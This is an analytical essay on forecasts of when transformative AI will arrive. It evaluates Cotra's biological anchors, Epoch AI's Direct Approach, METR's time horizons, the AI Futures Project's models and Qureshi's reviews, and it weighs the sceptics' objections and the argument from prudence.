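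Alexander concluded in February 2026 that no such break had occurred and that Cotra's main error was assuming algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, when they had improved about 3-fold. His figures came from an assessment by John Crox, who had checked similar assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, though she left out the growing length of training runs.

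Cotra's figure of 1.3 came mostly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model, AlexNet, had halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. Even 1.7 would have been far too low. Later research found that the measured speed varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

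Changing only this number raises growth under her later trends from about 2.5-fold to 5.6-fold a year, so growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 13 years instead of 26. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox corrected this extension more fully, using Epoch AI's growth figures, and its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander also faulted the model for too little uncertainty, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research had attributed this to the model's use of single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, where it should have used ranges.

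A critic on LessWrong replied that correcting one parameter would not fix the method. Averaging several guesses helps only if the process that produced them has some connection to the truth, and an estimate that comes almost entirely from nematodes suggests that this process had none. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so removing them barely changes the result. The critic thought that such absurd extremes were a reason to distrust the middle anchors too.

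The critic also thought that a break of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer on each question, and Cotra's trends in training compute don't include this extra computation. One commenter replied that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

Alexander has the stronger argument about E2, because the growth rates can be measured and correcting them moves the date by more than a decade. E1 remains untested. Alexander was encouraged that the corrected model gives 2030, close to what many people now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts. The only real test of the anchors would be how much compute the first TAI takes.

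### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu built the Direct Approach for Epoch AI in 2023. It gets E1 from the performance of language models rather than from the brain. They reasoned that if nobody can distinguish a machine's work on a task from a person's, the machine can replace the person at that task. They applied this to writing scientific papers, on the grounds that AI able to automate science would be transformative.

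Imagine a judge who reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more tokens the judge needs. Starting from even odds, 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1. Each token of human text adds, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the model's reducible loss, which is the part of its error in predicting text that a perfect model would avoid. The number of tokens an ideal judge needs is therefore roughly:

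*k* ≈ ln 9 / reducible loss

DeepMind researchers had published a formula for this loss in 2022, along with their model Chinchilla:

reducible loss = 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so its reducible loss was about 0.084 + 0.163, or 0.247. An ideal judge would need about nine tokens to identify Chinchilla's writing, which is ln 9 (about 2.2) divided by that loss.

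A human judge misses most of the evidence and so needs more text than an ideal judge. To estimate how much, Epoch AI multiplied the amount an ideal judge needs by a "human slowdown factor". An AI passes the test if a human judge would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains.

The scaling law gives the ideal judge's count, because the loss measures all the evidence in the text and only an ideal judge can use all of it. The slowdown factor then converts that count to the human judge's. Qureshi mistakenly swaps the two judges. The relationship between compute and *k* is a power law, and ten times the compute raises *k* by only about 40%. Qureshi calls it linear, but it forms a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic.

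Both points make a large difference to E1. Suppose that a paper has 10,000 tokens and that people need 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge to spot machine-written text. A model then passes when *k* reaches 200, which takes roughly 600 million times as much compute as Chinchilla's *k* of nine. If people were as good as an ideal judge, *k* would have to reach 10,000, and the compute requirement would be about a hundred billion times larger again.

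Epoch AI used ranges for both the slowdown factor and the length of text, then projected algorithms, spending and prices much as Cotra had. The model gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and 50% by 2033. TAI did not arrive by 2025, an outcome the model had put at 90% likely.

Epoch AI regarded the compute requirement as an upper bound, because AI might do science well without writing exactly as scientists do. That seems right, since the AI systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 did not first have to write papers indistinguishable from a mathematician's. But the bound covers only writing papers, which Epoch AI counted among the hardest bottlenecks in automating science. It does not cover laboratory work, for which Epoch AI had no comparable scaling data.

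The formula also comes from models trained on general internet text. Epoch AI replied that researchers had found similar laws for many kinds of data, and that it saw little reason to think scientific writing would be much harder to learn. It also responded to the worry that the pattern might break down at larger scales, saying that performance had already followed a power law over about 24 orders of magnitude of compute.

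Qureshi was more concerned that developers would run short of good data before models reached human level. More compute would then bring less improvement than the formula predicts. Believers in scaling could answer that models can generate their own training data or learn by playing against themselves, so progress would slow but not stop. Qureshi thought this slowdown would change the forecast only slightly, but the calculation above suggests otherwise. Because tenfold compute adds only 40% to *k*, even a modest loss of efficiency could raise the compute required by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI itself conceded that extrapolating to much bigger models would tend to produce large errors, and advised low confidence in the final numbers.

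### Measuring what AI can do instead

Forecasters have since turned to more direct measures of capability. In 2025 METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model it fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. METR calls *h* the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster towards the end of the period.

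In February 2026 Alexander described models as about to reach a horizon of one day, which they have since passed in software work. He also reported the AI Futures Project's guess that AI would seriously begin to improve itself at a horizon somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. Going from one working day to a month of 21 working days takes 4.4 doublings, which is 31 months if each doubling takes seven months and 18 if each takes four. Someone still has to choose the target horizon, so the uncertainty about E1 becomes uncertainty about that target.

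Cotra's horizon is how long feedback takes to arrive in training, while METR's is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Her short-horizon anchor allows for models that learn from short examples and go on to handle long tasks, so success on day-long tasks doesn't count against it. Alexander thought METR's results had ruled the anchor out, because models already do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative, but this argument uses METR's meaning of horizon rather than Cotra's.

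The AI Futures Project's models have also needed corrections. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group accepted a fix to an earlier version that would have moved its median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. Its current model simulates how automating research changes the pace of AI progress, and has since proved to underestimate that pace. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace.

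They kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The group also tried simpler extrapolations. One, based on AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027, depending on how it treated uncertainty. Another, based on the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, gave late 2027, and one based on staff's reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The group weighed all of these together to reach its overall forecast of 2027. Its members also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

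The February date deserves the least weight, because it comes from the few futures that were not ruled out, all of which had very low probability in the model. The simpler extrapolations avoid that problem but largely depend on the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate is also rough, since the group would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

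## How the review reasons from the forecasts to its conclusion

Neither the surveys nor the models fix a date for TAI, and Qureshi's conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. In the Convergence Analysis review, Qureshi argues from four claims:

1. Most recent median predictions put TAI 10 to 40 years away.
2. Forecasts have moved earlier over the past few years.
3. If neural networks keep improving with more computing power, TAI could arrive fairly soon.
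4. When the date is uncertain, planners should give short timelines some extra weight, because an early arrival leaves little time to act.

Qureshi concludes that short timelines deserve serious research and significant weight in planning. The claims about forecasts and computing power support the view that an early date is plausible. The claim about prudence is for readers who still doubt that.

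### Counting the forecasts

Ten to 40 years from March 2024 is 2034 to 2064. Qureshi gives no rule for counting the predictions, and the result depends on the rule. One simple rule is to count every entry in the summary table that gives a median year or a year for a 50% chance, which yields 18 medians. This leaves out the forecasting tournament, which asked only about fixed years, and people such as Kurzweil, who named a date without a probability.

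| Medians counted | Total | Before 2034 | 2034–2064 | After 2064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Without FAOL, the public and Amodei | 11 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Also without pre-2019 surveys and forecasts that newer ones replaced | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The top row is one short because the British public's median, 2030–2039, straddles 2034.

So "most" is true only if some forecasts are excluded. Qureshi gives reasons to discount the FAOL answers and the company leaders' dates, but does not argue for excluding the public's answers. A few misses are narrow. The Direct Approach's date of 2033 is nine years from 2024, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' date of 2068 is 44 years from 2024.

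This only slightly weakens the case for short timelines, because twice as many medians fall before the range as after it. Counting medians is a bigger problem, because a median doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. A forecast with a median of 2050 might put the chance of arrival by 2039 at 2% or at 20%, and Qureshi's own test for taking short timelines seriously is whether that chance exceeds 5 or 10%.

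Fourteen entries in the table give probabilities for more than one date, which is enough to estimate when each reaches 10%. Eleven of them reach 10% by 2039. The experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues reach it in 2043, and the 2022 FAOL answers reach it in 2050. The superforecasters reach it in 2039 if their probability rises in a straight line between their figures for 2030 and 2050. These dates are better evidence for Qureshi's conclusion than the count of medians, although a confident minority pulls up some of the survey averages.

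### Whether agreement is evidence

Forecasts can cluster for reasons that have nothing to do with when TAI will arrive. Platt's law is the observation that people always put advanced AI about 30 years away. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, and noted the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years. To avoid the same criticism, Vinge gave a specific range, 2005 to 2030. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky used the law against Cotra's 2020 report, whose median of about 2050 was also 30 years away.

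If the law held, the predicted date would move back a year every year. Some forecasts do fall at the traditional distance. Qureshi estimates that over a third of the review's medians were 20 to 40 years away when the forecasters made them, though under the counting rule above it is only five of 18. But the distances have not stayed constant. In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reproduces a graph of Metaculus forecasts in which AGI went from about 50 years away to about 5 in five years. If those forecasters had kept to a single date, it would have come only five years closer. However, LEAP's expert panel still had a median 24 years away in 2026.

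Platt's law is also not evidence for late dates. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and he predicted that someone would still be publishing a 30-year estimate two years before the end of the world. If he is right, a 30-year forecast is uninformative, and AGI could arrive earlier or later than forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala (*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, 2012) examined a longer record, 95 predictions made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year and found that about a third fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, a somewhat nearer cluster than Platt's. They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

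One of Armstrong and Sotala's main conclusions, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, came from an error. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), they mistook a spreadsheet column recording how people had arrived at their predictions for one recording whether those people were experts. Five people, including Kurzweil, ended up in both groups. When Armstrong compared the groups correctly, 27% of predictions by AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 54% of those by people working specifically on AGI. Predictions still clustered in that range, but much less strongly among ordinary AI researchers.

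Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 15 failed predictions showed the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence against the predictions than it seems, because only those whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, which excludes most long-range predictions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies a more definite bias, which is that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and to get their predictions published. AI Impacts still considered such predictions potentially fairly informative.

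Forecasters may also copy each other. In an information cascade, people make judgements in turn, each after seeing the earlier ones. Once several have agreed, the next person may reasonably follow them and ignore their own evidence, so further agreement adds no new information. Qureshi could not tell which forecasts were copies, but suggests that the British public might have picked up its dates from Metaculus and the American public from company leaders.

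A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this could matter. If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r*, the forecasts are worth roughly this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, eleven of them give less information than two independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, but some of the forecasts clearly overlap. Cotra supplies two of the eleven medians, one from her model and one from her later personal view. The Direct Approach shares her model's scaling hypothesis and much of its method for projecting compute.

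### The recent shift and the scaling hypothesis

Qureshi's claims about the median forecasts, the shift toward shorter timelines and the scaling hypothesis overlap in the same way. Many people who shortened their timelines after 2022 cited ChatGPT and the progress of the GPT models, which were also the main evidence for the scaling hypothesis. Treating the three claims as separate reasons therefore partly counts the same evidence three times.

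Qureshi was cautious about the shift, calling the longer history "lumpy" and leaving open whether the recent change was noise. But individual changes of mind still carried some weight, because people had given reasons for them, and Qureshi knew of no notable expert who had recently moved much later. That has since changed a little. Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, while that of Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI co-founder with a median of 2045 for automating all remote work, moved earlier. (Kokotajlo moved earlier again in April 2026.)

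Qureshi acknowledges that the review contains little argument for the scaling hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala explain why this matters by distinguishing "grind", meaning progress through hard work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well, but hardly anyone can predict when a new idea will arrive. Anyone who forecasts AI from computing power is treating its progress as grind, so they need a reason to think that no major insight is missing.

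In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted strong AI by about 2010. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second by then, which he thought was enough to match a brain. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

### The sceptics' case

Robin Hanson doubts all distant forecasts. He relies on construal-level theory, the idea from social psychology that people think of distant events in simple, abstract terms and of near ones in messy detail. Someone who says TAI will arrive within 40 years is thinking in "far mode" and tends to be overconfident. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that people give different dates if asked when most people will lose their jobs. The gap between HLMI and FAOL fits this well, because the respondents who gave the later dates had just been thinking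 about particular occupations.

But Hanson's argument against confidence applies equally to his own forecast. *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he thought human-level AI was a century or perhaps several centuries away, so his forecast was also made in far mode. Near-mode forecasts can be wrong too, since most of the short-range forecasters Todd reviewed had expected too little progress.

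Hanson also thought the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones, which repeatedly gave way to "AI winters" of disappointment. Hanson added that if progress comes in many small steps and nobody knows how many remain, the next few are unlikely to be the last. For example, someone with no idea where they stood on a 100-year path would see only a 5% chance of being in its last five years. But the same reasoning gives a 15% chance of being in its last 15 years, which is enough to pass Qureshi's test.

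The boom Hanson discussed in 2019 had not ended by late 2026. Forecasters now have better measures of progress, such as METR's time horizons, though they still disagree about how much more progress is needed. An AI winter remains possible because larger training runs depend on investors continuing to pay for them.

Melanie Mitchell argued in *Why AI is harder than we think* (2021) that belief in short timelines rests on four fallacies. Qureshi describes the fallacies without evaluating them, yet says none of the objections in the review seriously undermines its findings. Progress since 2021 makes some evaluation possible.

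Mitchell describes a "first step fallacy", the mistake of treating success in a narrow field as a step towards general intelligence. She likens this, in a borrowed comparison, to counting a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon. The objection applies better to a program that only plays Go than to the language models of 2026, which people use for software, mathematics and much else. These models are still much less capable at physical work.

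Another fallacy is to assume that the tasks that are hard for people are also the ones that are hard for machines. Mitchell's example is that computers mastered Go, while charades, which children can play, is likely to remain difficult for them. Events have supported her, as AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics decades before researchers expected it to, while forecasters still disagree about when robots will do household chores. This favours late dates for HLMI, which must be able to do every task, but not necessarily for TAI, which could transform society without doing all of them.

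Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", words such as "learning" and "understanding" that make machines sound more human than they are. The warning matters less for forecasts that extrapolate measured results. METR records whether a model finished a task, and a mathematician can check a proof without deciding whether the AI understood it.

Finally, Mitchell questions the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. If thinking depends on having a body, software alone may never reach human-level intelligence. Qureshi replies that developers could give an AI sensors and limbs. Since then, software alone has done research-level mathematics and day-long programming tasks, so at least that much intellectual work doesn't require a body.

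### The argument from prudence

Even if all four fallacies were common, exposing a bad argument for an early date would not show that TAI will arrive late. It would leave readers less certain, and Qureshi advises uncertain readers to err slightly on the side of caution. If TAI comes soon, policymakers will have to act quickly and redirect substantial resources.

Whether this is good advice depends on what the caution costs. Let *p* be the probability of a short timeline, *B* the benefit of having prepared for one if it happens, and *C* the cost of that preparation if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile when:

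*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

At a probability of 10%, the benefit has to be more than nine times the cost. Qureshi explains why the benefit could be large but does not discuss the cost, or whether hurried preparation would work. The condition is easy to meet for research into short timelines, which is cheap, but much harder to meet for a policy that would be very expensive if TAI took another 30 years.

Ord's median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that a range this wide is the right response to lasting disagreement among experts. Kokotajlo, whom people usually associate with very early dates, also has a broad distribution. In the version Ord discusses, the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but the chance that it arrives by then is only 27%, and the chance that it arrives after 2050 is more than 10%.

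A planner who prepares only for early TAI gives up projects that take longer to have an effect, such as founding a research field or building a career in government. Ord thinks people exaggerate how much early TAI reduces the value of such projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of TAI arriving first at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. People who warn of an early date also risk losing their credibility if it passes without TAI.

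Ord still wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival, but he worries that people already working on AI risk may be betting on it rather than just hedging against it. Those people are the main readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong, where Qureshi published, so the advice to give short timelines extra weight may have mainly reached people who were already doing so.

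A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Broad Timelines* disagreed, arguing that work aimed at an early arrival does more good because an early arrival is more dangerous. The commenter also gave about a 25% chance to full automation of AI research within two and a half years. Ord partly agrees, since he thinks AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. Their remaining disagreement is largely about probabilities, and METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic strengthens the commenter's case.

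A reader of Qureshi's review wrote that as TAI gets closer, politics and investment should account for more of the variation in when it arrives. For example, Sam Altman might greatly expand the supply of chips, or an accident might lead to strict regulation. Either change could reinforce itself, making very early and very late dates more likely. Qureshi agreed that this deserved study and said the review had focused more on how much compute TAI needs than on how soon developers would get it. If the reader is right, the date depends partly on the policies planners choose, so planners cannot treat it only as something to predict.

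### How "short" changes its meaning

The review at first uses "short" to mean about 15 years, but by the end it means the lower end of a 40-year range. Qureshi widened the definition because the 15-year limit excluded forecasts of 25 or 35 years, which sceptics such as Hanson and Mitchell would also reject.

The wider definition describes the debate better but weakens the argument. The clustering of medians supports the claim that transformative AI will arrive within a few decades. Only two of the eleven medians left after the main exclusions are short on the original definition (Metaculus's 2031 and the Direct Approach's 2033). But the call for quick and decisive action makes most sense under that definition, because 25 years would leave time to found institutions and train people. Qureshi therefore uses evidence for short timelines in the wider sense to support a call for action that fits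 the original sense better.

The conclusion still holds in its narrow sense because the 10% years, by which the forecasts give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving, directly support it. They support only the claim that arrival by 2039 is likely enough to plan for, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will probably happen.

### The argument in the 2025 report

Qureshi returned to the subject in 2025 with *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a 140-page report for Convergence Analysis that defines "short" as arrival by 2035. It relies little on other people's forecasts and instead examines how AI could improve fast enough to meet that date, which the 2024 review had largely taken for granted.

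One route to TAI by 2035 is compute scaling. It would work only if compute remains the main driver of progress and developers obtain enough of it in time. Either condition could fail. Developers might run out of good data, money or electricity, or find that language models need a new kind of algorithm.

The other route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In the form Qureshi calls direct, AI systems replace human researchers, and many copies work in parallel on a more capable generation, which then does the same. Whether this leads to TAI by 2035 depends on when it starts, how far away TAI is then, how fast each round goes and how long the process lasts. Sceptics expect it to slow as researchers use up the easy improvements. Qureshi replies that progress need not accelerate indefinitely to reach TAI by 2035.

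There are also indirect forms, which partly address the reader's comment about politics and investment. For example, useful AI attracts money that pays for more research, and competition between countries gives governments a reason to support it.

Qureshi describes seven scenarios, five of them based on these mechanisms:

| Scenario | Compute scaling stalls? | What gets AI to TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
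| Straight Path | No | More compute, with quick fixes for problems such as scarce data |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Investment and other resources that successful AI attracts |
| New Spark | Yes | AI researchers that keep progress at its current pace |
| New Engine | Yes | AI researchers that speed progress up |
| Dual Engine | No | More compute and AI researchers together |
| Two further scenarios | Not central | A new approach to building AI |

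Qureshi argues that having several plausible routes should raise confidence in short timelines. A reader asked whether seven plausible scenarios add up to a likely outcome. They might, depending on how probable each one is. If the scenarios don't overlap, seven at 3% each total 21%, while seven at 10% each total 70%. But dividing one possibility into several does not make it more probable, and three of the seven scenarios depend on AI taking over AI research within the decade. Qureshi had tried to build a model to estimate the probabilities, but abandoned it because small changes to the inputs produced wildly different results.

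The report's most useful claim may be that if direct recursive improvement begins within a few years, it is hard to argue that TAI won't arrive by 2035. METR's November 2026 estimate, which attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. Qureshi's condition is stricter because it requires systems that can do nearly all of a researcher's work with little supervision.
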